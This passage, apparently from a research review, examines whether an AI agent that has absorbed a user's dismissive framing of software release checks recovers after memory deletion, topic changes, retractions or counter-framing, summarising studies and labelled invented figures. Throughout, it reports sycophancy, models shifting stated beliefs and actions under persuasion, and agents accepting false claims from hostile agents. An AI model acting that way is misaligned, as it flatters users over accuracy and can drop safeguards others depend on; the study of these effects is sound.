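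A framing may also be more likely than a token to reach the summaries. In that study, Gemma's recall of exact strings from the chat histories fell from about 0.40 with raw turns to 0.32 with one-sentence summaries, while its recall of facts that can be paraphrased barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.43. The figure of roughly 20% may therefore underestimate the residue for material like "lean releases".

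Ohrimenko tried searching by meaning instead on 20 of the personal-fact cases, deleting every message whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the model still answered 9% of questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required lowering the threshold to 0.1, which cut accuracy on the kept facts to 25.8%. The problem would probably be worse with a framing, because a request to forget the owner's view of the release checks resembles any message about release checks, including the review log and rollback instructions that the agent needs.

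The closest test to the red-tape case is *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 456 secrets written into fifteen conversations averaging 2,893 turns. For each secret, one message states it and about eight other ordinary messages imply it. For instance, a user wants the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife, but the contract, a company filing and a dinner record still reveal this when read together.

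After the researchers deleted the message that stated the secret, a model given the surviving clues could still recover it in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the memory system and model. They then had a model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty that the system had retrieved for the request. Ten deletions would always have been enough to remove every clue, but 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable. The search was the main obstacle, because the twenty messages it retrieved contained only about half of the clues. Secrets whose clues named the same people or firms as the request but used different wording were the hardest to delete.

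The assistants often appeared to have forgotten more than they had. In a system that stored and retrieved single turns, deleting the explicit message reduced correct answers from 91–95% to 57–60% when the assistants did their own search. When the same models were given the surviving clues directly, they answered 96–99% correctly. Similarly, after a partial clearing, an agent could draft one neutral release plan but bring back the framing in another because a differently worded request retrieved an old note. A test of clearing should therefore use several questions.

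Removing about three well-chosen messages was enough, on average, to make one of these secrets impossible to infer, but a framing like "red tape" doesn't depend on any particular remark. Each complaint may add a little to the effect, and no study has measured how much remains when half of them are gone. A few stray remarks may have no effect, but a single saved line can be enough, as Cahyono's preference for short answers showed.

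Instead of searching for the right text, one could delete everything derived from any message about the checks. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much this would delete. If a system has to forget a share p of all messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. If 1% of messages have to go, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but a summary based on 300 has only a 5% chance. Summaries that build on older summaries do draw on hundreds of messages, so for an agent with a long history, thorough deletion comes close to a full reset. Rebuilding the summaries from the remaining messages would preserve more, provided the agent still has those messages.

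### What the controls in current assistants do

Commercial assistants have separate controls for different data stores. Ding and colleagues observe that ChatGPT handles deletion separately for memory, chat history, files and connected apps, and that there is little public information on how deleting something affects text derived from it.

Deleting a chat removes its messages but may leave notes made from them. OpenAI warns that a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from. Claude's memory entries also stay after the user deletes the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The older version of Claude's memory, which some enterprise customers still have, does remove deleted conversations from its summary. In Gemini, deleting a chat also deletes documents created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini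 Apps*. Google notes elsewhere that deleting a chat with a Gem, a customised version of the assistant with its own instructions, doesn't delete the Gem, so a Gem told to "cut red tape" would keep that instruction.

Deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT stops the assistant from using that entry but leaves every mention in past chats, which the assistant may also consult. To remove the information completely, OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, Library files and connected apps. The summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often and doesn't delete it from its source. Claude has a separate setting for searching past chats. Gemini users manage saved information under "Personal context",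 as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes, and delete chats elsewhere.

Switching memory off often deletes less than users might expect. ChatGPT keeps past chats and may create new memories from them if the user switches memory back on. If the user turns off only the reference to chat history, ChatGPT schedules the information it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Claude lets users pause memory, which keeps the existing entries without using them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them all. In the Copilot app that Microsoft released on 18 August 2026, switching off saved memories doesn't delete them, and users also have to choose "Delete all memories". Microsoft said at the time of the older app that switching off personalisation and memory made Copilot forget what it had remembered.

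An agent that can't read its memory store gets the same inputs as it would if the store were empty. Pausing memory can therefore remove the framing from the answers for as long as the pause lasts, if nothing else brings it in. ChatGPT's temporary chats come close to a fresh agent when the user selects "Unpersonalized", which excludes existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, though OpenAI makes an exception for limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. As a rough test of whether the clearing worked, the owner could ask such a chat and her cleared assistant the same question, several times each.

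The table compares the main operations. None of them changes the weights.

| Operation | Message history | Summaries and saved notes | Files and connected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the assistant to forget | Stays, with the request added | May change if the assistant edits its notes | Stay |
| Delete a chat | Removes that chat | Separate memories can stay in ChatGPT and stay in Claude | Gemini deletes documents created in the chat; ChatGPT's Library and connected apps need separate action |
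| Delete one saved memory | Stays | Removes that entry only | Stay |
| Switch memory off or pause it | Stays | Claude and the new Copilot app keep existing entries | Stay |
| Reset or delete all memories | Stays; may still be searchable | Claude and Copilot delete all saved entries; ChatGPT deletes what its summary shows | Stay |
| Use an unpersonalised temporary chat in ChatGPT | Stays, but this chat doesn't use remembered information from it | Stay, but this chat doesn't use them | Stay; this chat doesn't use plugins |
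| Delete raw records from a memory system | Removes the selected records | Existing summaries stay | Stay |
| Delete records and all text derived from them | Removes the records and the replies that depended on them | Removes or rebuilds them, if the system recorded their sources | Only if the system tracks them too |
| Start a new agent with empty stores and an empty workspace | None | None | None |

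## What lingers when the conversation simply moves on?

Often nobody clears the context or retracts what was said. The software owner complains about red tape in the morning, spends the afternoon on an office lease, and then asks the agent to write her colleague's release plan in the same session. Unless the agent has compacted the session, her complaints are still in the context when it writes the plan. Researchers have measured how far a long context moves a model's answers and how much one answer affects the next. None of the experiments below deliberately changes the subject and then returns to it, as the owner does, so their results apply only indirectly to her case.

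### How far talking and reading move a model

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context, and asked the question again. In the talking tasks, models talked with another model, not a user. Two models with opposing views debated, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a set technique, such as presenting facts. They argued about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, half of it conservative and half progressive, and answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control.

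GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate, and Grok 4 did so in 27.2% of cases after reading texts from the opposing side. The models had to choose between two opposing statements before and after the task, and a different choice counted as a change. On a separate agreement scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points from its starting position. The researchers chose debate questions on which the models disagreed, so the debate figure isn't a rate for questions in general.

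After reading, GPT-5 switched its answers on 13.5% of the survey questions, counting switches in either direction. Its net movement was only 7.2 points towards the conservative side after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards the progressive side after progressive ones, so many of the switches cancelled out. Some were probably ordinary variation between runs, but none of the tasks gave the models neutral text of the same length, which would have shown how many.

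A smaller experiment in the same paper tests framing more directly. With three conservative texts and ten survey topics, Grok 4 switched in 90% of cases, and it did so just as often after the researchers masked the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic. Geng and colleagues conclude that the texts' broader framing causes the shift more than their explicit statements about the topic do. But the ten closest sentences alone produced switches in 76.7% of cases, so the explicit statements were nearly enough too. If framings work the same way, an agent could pick one up from the owner's general impatience with procedure, even if she rarely mentioned the checks.

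The researchers also tested whether models' actions changed along with their stated beliefs. In one scenario, the model worked at a border checkpoint and used a tool to approve or deny an applicant whose documents were missing. A judge model counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. After reading, Grok 4 switched its actions in 23.3% of cases, close to the 27.2% for its stated beliefs. The two rates were further apart for other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched its stated beliefs in 13.0% of cases and its actions in 25.6%, so the shift in a model's stated beliefs doesn't reliably predict how much its actions will shift.

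The researchers took all of these measurements right after the task, on the topic the model had just discussed or read about. These results correspond to the "during" measurement of a residual ratio. The researchers took no "after" measurement and leave open how long the shifts last.

### Whether one answer shapes the next

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was more likely to refuse, be sycophantic or hallucinate (give a false or nonsensical answer) if it had done the same in its previous answer. On one set of harmful requests, three open-weight models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other answer. The carry-over is the difference between these rates, 0.57. The paper reports it as the probability of refusing after a refusal (0.90) plus the probability of not refusing after a non-refusal (0.67), which comes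 to 1.57. A sum of 1 would mean no carry-over.

The researchers' other measure uses hidden states, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. They separately averaged the hidden states at the start of answers that showed a behaviour and at the start of answers that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. A wide angle means the model represents the two kinds of answer very differently.

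| Behaviour | Sum of transition probabilities, two datasets | Angle between hidden states | Sum with the question held fixed, Llama-3.1-8B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 34° to 67° | 1.17 and 1.05 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 and 1.14 | 15° to 28° | 1.20 and 1.13 |
| Hallucination | 1.13 and 1.12 | 6° to 14° | 1.03 and 1.03 |

Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, behaviours that carried over more also tended to have hidden states that were further apart (rank correlation 0.78). The researchers describe this as a geometric trap, but a correlation can't show that the geometry keeps the model in its old behaviour. Much of the correlation comes from refusal scoring high on both measures and hallucination scoring low on both.

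Part of the carry-over also has a simpler explanation. The researchers put similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent, so a request that deserved a refusal was often followed by another that did. To check this, they kept the question the same and varied only whether the previous answer had shown the behaviour. The last column of the table totals their figures for this test. Refusal carries over much less here, and no more than sycophancy does. The test used one model and only questions that had received both kinds of answer, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the previous answer probably does have an effect, though a smaller one than in the main figures, and refusal may not belong at the top of the ranking.

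Sycophancy is the closest of the three to an absorbed framing. When the user suggested a correct answer, the sum was 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the sums were 1.05 and 0.99. These models therefore showed almost no carry-over in the more worrying kind of sycophancy, siding with a user who is wrong.

### Changing the subject

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated, most of the carry-over disappeared, even for refusal. The angles between hidden states stayed about the same, so the models still represented refusing and answering differently, but their last answer was no longer a good predictor of the next one. But shuffling also separated similar questions, so the measured carry-over would have fallen even if earlier answers had no influence.

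If the result holds for framings, the owner's complaints should have little effect on what the agent writes about the lease. But her complaints are still in the context, and the request for a release plan is closely related to them. A framing that depends on related subjects could be absent from twenty answers about the lease and return in the plan. A neutral answer on a new subject is therefore weak evidence that the agent has dropped the framing.

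The unrelated turns may still help by diluting the complaints, much as a long conversation may weaken the effect of a saved profile. A researcher could test this by inserting 0, 10 or 100 turns about the lease between the complaints and the request for the plan, and adding the same turns to the clean baseline. If the residual ratio falls as more turns are added, the framing fades within the session, but if the ratio stays level, changing the subject only hides the framing.

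### Drift that levels off

A framing could also grow steadily stronger over a long session if each slanted answer encouraged a more slanted one. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of growth in a different setting, where models drift away from an assigned goal. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone. Over eight turns, the user asked for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, then further departures from the instructions. In another task, models played customers with fixed goals in a simulated shop and airline.

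At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence went up and down but didn't keep growing. To estimate the level it settled at, they fitted a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

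change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

The expected change is zero when the divergence equals −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so this divergence was 20.4.

The negative slope is weak evidence for Dongre and colleagues' interpretation that a restoring force pulls a model back when it has drifted far. If the divergence at each turn were a random draw around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. The slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B were −0.96 and −1.05. The results support a plateau over a few turns, but they don't show that anything pulls the model back towards it.

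Reminders of the goal reduced the drift somewhat. In the customer simulations, average divergence fell by 6% to 12% in the three models tested, and a judge model rated how well they kept to their goals 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale. In some cases the drift resumed after the reminder. The results for the rewriting task are less clear. The paper describes a consistent fall in the estimated levels, but the level for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The level for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but its slope with reminders was −2.44, which taken literally means swings that grow from turn to turn instead of settling.

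The user in the rewriting task kept pushing throughout, so the plateau there doesn't show what happens in the red-tape case, where the owner has stopped complaining. It does suggest that by the fortieth complaint, further ones may add little. Similarly, Geng and colleagues found that most of the models' stated beliefs shifted in the early rounds of persuasion, although their actions kept shifting in later rounds. In the red-tape case, a reminder might be a standing instruction to say what each check protects against, repeated before the agent drafts a plan. It would restate the agent's task without retracting anything the owner had said.

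### The user's words or the model's own replies

Either the owner's complaints or the agent's replies in the old turns could carry the framing. Her complaints may influence the model directly, because it takes them as a sign of what she wants or because they make delay the most prominent fact about the checks. The replies could matter because a language model continues the text it receives, so if the agent has already written "let's trim the red tape", another answer like it fits the transcript. A reply can also distort what the user said. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) gives an example from the author's own chats in which the assistant restated a plan to do something later as a decision not to do it.

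The debate results suggest that a model's tendency to agree with its earlier replies isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5 began each debate by defending its own view, which should have kept it from switching, yet it switched in more than half the cases. The reading task doesn't isolate outside influence either, because the prompt asked the model to summarise the text in its own words.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones in real conversations. A judge model flagged 14.3% of 729 GPT-5.2 answers as wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply. Most often, the answer followed the assumptions or task of that reply instead of the user's latest instruction. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method, but the model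 kept a setting from the first.

The researchers then kept the user's messages and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge didn't find the problem in any of the retested cases. This suggests the replies were the source, but the test was easy to pass because a model can't copy a setting from a reply that is no longer there. The researchers also retested only answers the judge had already flagged, and some of those might have come out differently on any second attempt.

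Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a larger experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. A simulated user gave each task over several messages. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.068 when "Acknowledged" was repeated to match the length of the original replies and 0.069 when it was used once, so the shorter context doesn't explain the effect.

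The small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks scored as right or wrong, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures. The replies had evidently contained mistakes in some conversations and useful work in others.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. About 58% of these replacements made no difference, 32% improved the result and 11% made it worse. The 32% is probably too high, since some failed conversations would succeed on any new attempt. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice, 72% had the same kind of effect all three times. How far the reply was from the final request hardly mattered. If framings behave the same way, a single "let's trim the red tape" from the start of a session could still affect the plan. In Simhi and colleagues' study of successive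 answers, however, the latest answer had the most influence.

### An experiment that would separate them

These swaps measured errors and task scores, but the same method would work for framings. A researcher could write two versions of the owner's messages, one that complains about red tape and one that discusses the releases neutrally. The researcher would also write two versions of the agent's replies, one that adopts her framing and one that doesn't. Combining them gives four histories, each of which would continue with the same turns about the lease and end with the request for the colleague's plan. The invented figures below show the share of plans that give no reason for the rollback test.

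| Invented case | Agent's replies are neutral | Agent's replies adopt the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's messages are neutral | 10% | 40% |
| Owner complains about red tape | 20% | 60% |

Here the owner's complaints alone add 10 points and the agent's replies alone add 30. Together they add 50, so the remaining 10 points come from the combination. With results like these, an application could remove much of the framing by rewording the agent's old replies and leaving the owner's messages unchanged. If the complaints alone added 30 points and the replies only 10, rewording the replies would remove much less of it.

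The neutral replies should contain the same facts about the releases as the originals, so that the experiment doesn't also remove information the agent needs for the plan. They should also read like real replies. When Huang and colleagues filled the history with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 in one case apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

The history in which only the agent talks about red tape is the least natural of the four, because the agent raises the complaint unprompted. To test whether it matters who complains, the researcher could put the same sentence, such as "these checks mostly slow us down", in the owner's message in one history and in the agent's reply in another, then compare the plans. This design would still leave out how the owner would have reacted to the agent. If the agent had kept explaining what the checks were for, she might have complained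 more, or changed her mind.

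## Does telling the agent to drop the framing undo it?

The owner can also retract her complaints, for example by telling the agent that she was wrong about the checks and that it should ignore her remarks about red tape. As with a request to forget, the complaints stay in the context and the new message is added after them. The fullest test of such retractions is Shnaidman's experiment, which used wrong answers instead of framings.

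### Pressing a wrong answer and taking it back

Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: three sizes of Qwen2.5, two sizes of Gemma 2, plus Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. This gave 14 pairs of model and question set.

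For each question, Shnaidman picked one wrong option at random in advance and used it with every model. A simulated user argued for that option in three messages, saying first that it "might be" the answer, then that they were "pretty sure", and finally that it was "definitely" correct. Each time, the user asked the model to answer again. A fourth message mildly suggested ignoring the user's preference. Shnaidman then applied one of the recovery operations in the table. A pair counted as restored only if its average results returned to the clean baseline within the strict limits described earlier, including a residue of at most 0.025.

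| Operation | What the model receives before it answers | Pairs restored, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Full history, then a request to ignore the user's preference completely | 2 |
| Retraction | Full history, then the user's admission that the claim was incorrect | 2 |
| System reset | Full history, with an instruction in the system prompt to ignore unsupported claims | 2 |
| Self-verification | Full history, then an instruction to check internally which option is correct | 3 |
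| Neutral summary | Two lines saying that the conversation discussed some options and verified none | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction | The question, its options and a note that earlier claims are excluded | 12 |
| Truncation | The reset request and the question | 14 |
| Deletion | The question alone | 14 |

Removing the history usually restored the clean answers, which rarely happened when the history was kept. But deletion was bound to succeed, because it gave the model the same text as the clean measurement. The truncation result is slightly more informative, because truncation kept the request to reset.

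Shnaidman wrote the neutral summary and the reconstruction as fixed texts, so they don't show how well a model's own summary would work. Neither text revealed which option the user had pushed, yet the summary failed the strict test in three pairs and the reconstruction failed it in two. Those failures probably come from the changed wording of the prompt, so the test is hard to pass even when no trace of the user's claim is left. Some of the failures after a reset may also be near misses, such as Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, which had a residue of 0.037.

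The counts also don't show how much a reset achieved. These three rows give the average probability of the advocated wrong answer and residual ratios calculated from the published figures.

| Model and question set | Clean | During | After reset | Residue | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 0.262 | 0.29 |
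| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 0.659 | 0.80 |

The same request removed nearly all of the shift in the first case and only a fifth of it in the last. Only 2 of the 14 pairs recovered, but asking still had an effect. Across all 14, the mean residue was about 0.41 of the mean shift, so an ordinary reset undid more than half of the shift on average.

All seven models had a larger residue on MMLU-Pro than on TruthfulQA, possibly because they knew fewer of the MMLU-Pro answers and so were less able to correct themselves once the user withdrew the framing. That can't be the whole explanation, because models also failed questions they could otherwise answer. After the reset, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 80.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly in a clean context.

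The controls described earlier rule out several other explanations, such as the length of the conversation or the repetition of an old option letter. A reset request with no pressure before it barely changed the answers (a residue of −0.002), so the request itself does no harm. The residue also didn't depend on the wrong answer being plausible. In the third of questions where the wrong answer was least plausible, the models gave it a probability of 0.0001 in a clean context and 0.23 after pressure and reset.

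### Removing some of the complaints

An application could remove only the worst parts of the history instead of keeping or deleting all of it. Shnaidman tried this on the five pairs where resets had worked badly, always keeping the reset request at the end.

| History kept | Mean residue |
|---|---|
| All of the user's pressure | 0.462 |
| Without the strongest message | 0.408 |
| Without the medium and strongest messages | 0.278 |
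| No pressure at all | 0.001 |

The weakest of the three remarks, that the answer "might be" the wrong option, still sustained 60% of the residue. If framings behave the same way, deleting the owner's angriest complaints but keeping her passing ones would leave much of the framing in place.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern among agents that schedule meetings over shared message boards. Hostile agents had repeatedly and falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted this claim and asked the same agent again. With the complete conversation, 58% of answers were false. After the researchers removed the messages that a scoring method had identified as supporting the claim, 2% were false. Removing the same number of messages at random left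 41% false. Removing only the most important message left 50% false, because the other repetitions were still there.

Selective removal can therefore work without wiping the conversation, as long as it includes the repetitions. This is easier for a claim about travel than for a framing, which may be spread across remarks that never mention the checks.

### Evidence in place of deletion

Shnaidman also tried leaving the history intact and adding a block of "trusted evidence" to the reset request. Accuracy across the 14 pairs rose from 0.368 with the request alone to 0.929, and the models chose the advocated answer on 4.3% of questions, down from 41.2%.

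The evidence came from the benchmark's own reference material or correct answers, so the models had in effect received the answer. On MMLU-Pro, they answered an average of 37.2% of questions correctly in a clean context and 90.3% with the evidence. A remedy that restored their normal behaviour would have brought them back to 37.2%. The result still shows that a history full of pressure doesn't stop a model from using good information it is given. Shnaidman presents the condition as an upper bound, not as something one could deploy.

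The source of the information matters as well as its content. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave models the same false claim from different sources. The models followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user stated it as a belief, and the official result of a lookup tool was among the most influential sources. If this holds for agents at work, the owner's "I was wrong" may influence an agent less than a review log it fetches itself. The claims in that study were false, though, so a misleading file would influence the agent just as much.

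A framing has no correct answer to look up in a log, so the closest substitute would be to give the agent the information the framing left out, such as a short description of the failures each check has caught and how long each check takes. The agent could then at least list the reasons for the rollback test.

### How far the results carry over

The age and size of the models seriously limit these findings. All seven date from 2023 or 2024 and the largest has 14 billion parameters, while commercial agents in 2026 run on far more capable models. Among the smaller models, the residue on MMLU-Pro fell as size increased, from 0.634 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.262 for the 7B version, and from 0.734 to 0.274 between the two Gemma models. But Qwen2.5-14B did no better than the 7B version, at 0.272, so the trend gives little basis for guessing what a current model would do.

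The pressure was also unlike ordinary conversation. The user repeated one claim in three set phrases and demanded a new answer each time, whereas the owner grumbles for weeks and never asks the agent to agree. Her framing might be easier to drop because she is less insistent. It might also be harder to drop, because it is less clear what a retraction covers after thirty remarks than after a single claim.

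Shnaidman's models also had to reply with a single letter, so the self-verification prompt asked for a check but left no room to write one out. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested how models respond when a user objects to their multiple-choice answer without giving a reason. Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when its reply was limited to 96 tokens, and 43.2% when the limit was 1,024. With the higher limit it also abandoned more of its right answers (13.6%, up from 8.4%), but the objection raised its overall accuracy by 5.7 points, whereas with the lower limit it reduced accuracy slightly. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, never changed an answer when it had to reply at once. Lee tested objections rather than retractions, on models of at most 8 billion parameters, but the result suggests that "3 of 14" understates what self-verification could do for an agent that writes out its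 reasoning.

More reasoning doesn't always help a model ignore outdated text. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a long stream of updates to 46 categories, such as a new artist under "visual art", and asked for the latest entry in each. Accuracy fell steadily as the outdated entries piled up, and models that reason before answering did no better in three of four comparisons. Some models could correctly say that the answer was at the very end of the text but still gave an old one. It seems that outdated text can interfere with an answer even when no user has argued for it.

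Wang and Sun also inserted instructions into the stream of updates telling a model to forget all the previous updates to a category. This improved accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Errors clustered around the instruction, and models tended to return the entries just before it. A fake task boundary did work. They inserted an invented exchange in which the user asked for all the current entries and the assistant gave them, followed by a new request with the remaining updates. With this boundary, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45.

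In the red-tape case, this would mean explicitly closing the old task and opening the colleague's plan as a new one, which takes almost no effort to try. But the boundary weakens the influence of everything before it, including the facts about the releases that the agent still needs. These models also all date from early 2025 or before, and the larger ones resisted interference better, so today's models may benefit less from the boundary.

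### Questions with no correct answer

The nearest evidence on framings comes from *SWAY*, which used contested yes-or-no questions from debate websites. The researchers added a line to each question that leaned towards yes or no, with varying firmness, and computed

S = log₁₀ [ P(yes, when the user leans towards yes) / P(yes, when the user leans towards no) ]

A score of 0 means the user's leaning makes no difference. A score of 1 means the model answers yes ten times as often when the user leans toward yes, and a negative score means its answers shift away from the user's leaning.

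Telling the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence them was unreliable. It lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 but not to zero, had the least effect when the user sounded most certain, and raised Llama 4 Scout's score. A second method had the models work through five steps, including what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite and if the user had suggested nothing. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for the firmest wording from 1.40 to 0.02.

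The plain instruction was at some disadvantage in this comparison. Models given it had to reply with one word, while the other method included ten worked examples and room to reason, so part of the gain may come from the extra room that Lee describes. The user's leaning was also a single line in a fresh prompt, not the product of weeks of conversation. Still, the five steps are easy to adapt. Before drafting the plan, the agent could write down how it would present the checks to an owner who called them a safety net, and to one who had never mentioned them.

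Cheng and colleagues, whose advice questions had no correct answers either, found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning easily reduced some kinds of social sycophancy.

### Going too far the other way

The owner might both retract "red tape" and tell the agent that the checks are the company's safety net. That is also a user's framing, so the agent may absorb it too. Its next plan could then treat every check as indispensable and leave out how a delay would hurt the colleague's customers.

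Shnaidman's controls hint that a push toward the correct answer can also persist after a reset. When the user argued for the correct answer and then asked for a reset, that answer kept an average probability of 0.755, although in a clean context the models chose it for only about half of the questions. Such a push isn't a problem for factual questions, but a push toward either the "red tape" or the "safety net" framing distorts the plan.

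A measure that covers only one direction can miss the overshoot. In the invented figures below, a researcher counts two kinds of omission in the colleague's plans.

| Invented case | Clean | During | After a retraction | After "safety net" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with no reason for the rollback test | 10% | 60% | 35% | 2% |
| Plans that don't mention the cost of delay | 20% | 2% | 8% | 55% |

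The first measure can barely show the agent overshooting its starting point, because the share starts at 10% and can't fall below zero. Its residual ratio of −0.16 therefore makes the counter-framing appear to remove the original framing almost perfectly. On the second measure, the ratio is −1.94, so the agent has moved nearly twice as far in the new direction as it first moved in the old one. The retraction leaves ratios of 0.50 and 0.67, so half to two-thirds of the original shift remains. A study of counter-framing therefore needs at least one measure for each slant, and it should report the residual ratio with its sign.

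Shnaidman's main count of restored pairs may depend on how the test treats the sign of the residue. Based on the published limits and the figures for individual pairs, only Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA seems able to pass the strict test after an ordinary reset. The second restored pair may be Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA. Its residue of −0.058 is too large in absolute terms, so it would pass only if the test ignored falls below the baseline.

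The opposite-framing control described earlier can also detect overshoot if both simulated owners later withdraw their remarks in the same words. If the retraction works, both agents return to the clean baseline. If each agent still leans towards its own owner's view, the framing has left a residue, and if each now leans away from that view, the correction has gone too far. The *SWAY* score makes the same distinction for yes-or-no questions, and it detected overshoot in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model already tended to move against the user on the debate questions, and the five-step method pushed its score further, to −0.374 for the firmest wording. At that score, the model said yes less than half as often when the user leaned towards yes as when the user leaned towards no.

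An agent told to drop the framing may also become too vague, and a release plan that hedges about every check is no more use to the colleague than one that dismisses them. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added an instruction against sycophancy to questions that came with a user's mistaken belief. Where the instruction reduced errors that matched the belief, it did so by at most 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, it led DeepSeek and Doubao to express uncertainty on about a fifth of the questions they had been answering correctly.

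The agent may also stop listening to the owner when she is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods which make models yield less to unsupported pressure often make them respond less to genuine evidence as well. To check for this, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user tentatively suggest the correct answer. Models trained with its method accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of these suggestions, depending on the model. To test the agent in a similar way, the owner could mention, after her retraction, that the deployment tool already runs the same rollback test. An agent that has recovered should drop its duplicate test, while one that has become too resistant to the owner may defend it.

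### When the correction comes

A correction seems to work best before the model has started to build on the mistake. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 400 mathematics questions along with faulty equations from a supposed user, and looked only at the questions each model could solve without the equations. Instructions to correct any misinformation, with demonstrations, recovered little of the lost accuracy.

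| Model | Accuracy without faulty equations | With them | With them and the instruction | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% | 1.45 |

The instruction made the smallest model worse. It now tried to correct the equations in about half of its answers, but nearly all of these attempts introduced or left errors. The same instruction lowered even GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions without faulty equations by about two points.

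Feng and colleagues inserted a true correction at different points in the reasoning of three small Llama models. It helped most in the first tenth of the steps, and less the later it came. For the 1B model, a correction after the first tenth could leave accuracy lower than no correction at all. Even a correction in the first step didn't fully restore the models' accuracy. The 11B model still fell about 13% short of its original accuracy, and the 1B model 35% short.

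These positions are steps within a single answer, so the results are little help in deciding whether the owner should retract in week two or week six. Shnaidman doesn't help either, because the retraction always followed soon after the pressure. The results do favour telling the agent to drop the framing before it drafts the colleague's plan over asking it to repair a finished draft whose headings and order already follow the old framing.

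### Corrections in people

People have a similar problem, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. They may accept that a claim was false and still rely on it when drawing conclusions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises this research. According to a meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, corrections reduce the influence of misinformation without fully erasing it, and their success depends on factors such as timing, repetition, the source's credibility and how well they fit the audience's worldview. Corrections seem to strengthen the false belief only rarely. Wood and Porter looked for this effect among thousands of people and across dozens of disputed issues, and found that beliefs generally moved towards the facts.

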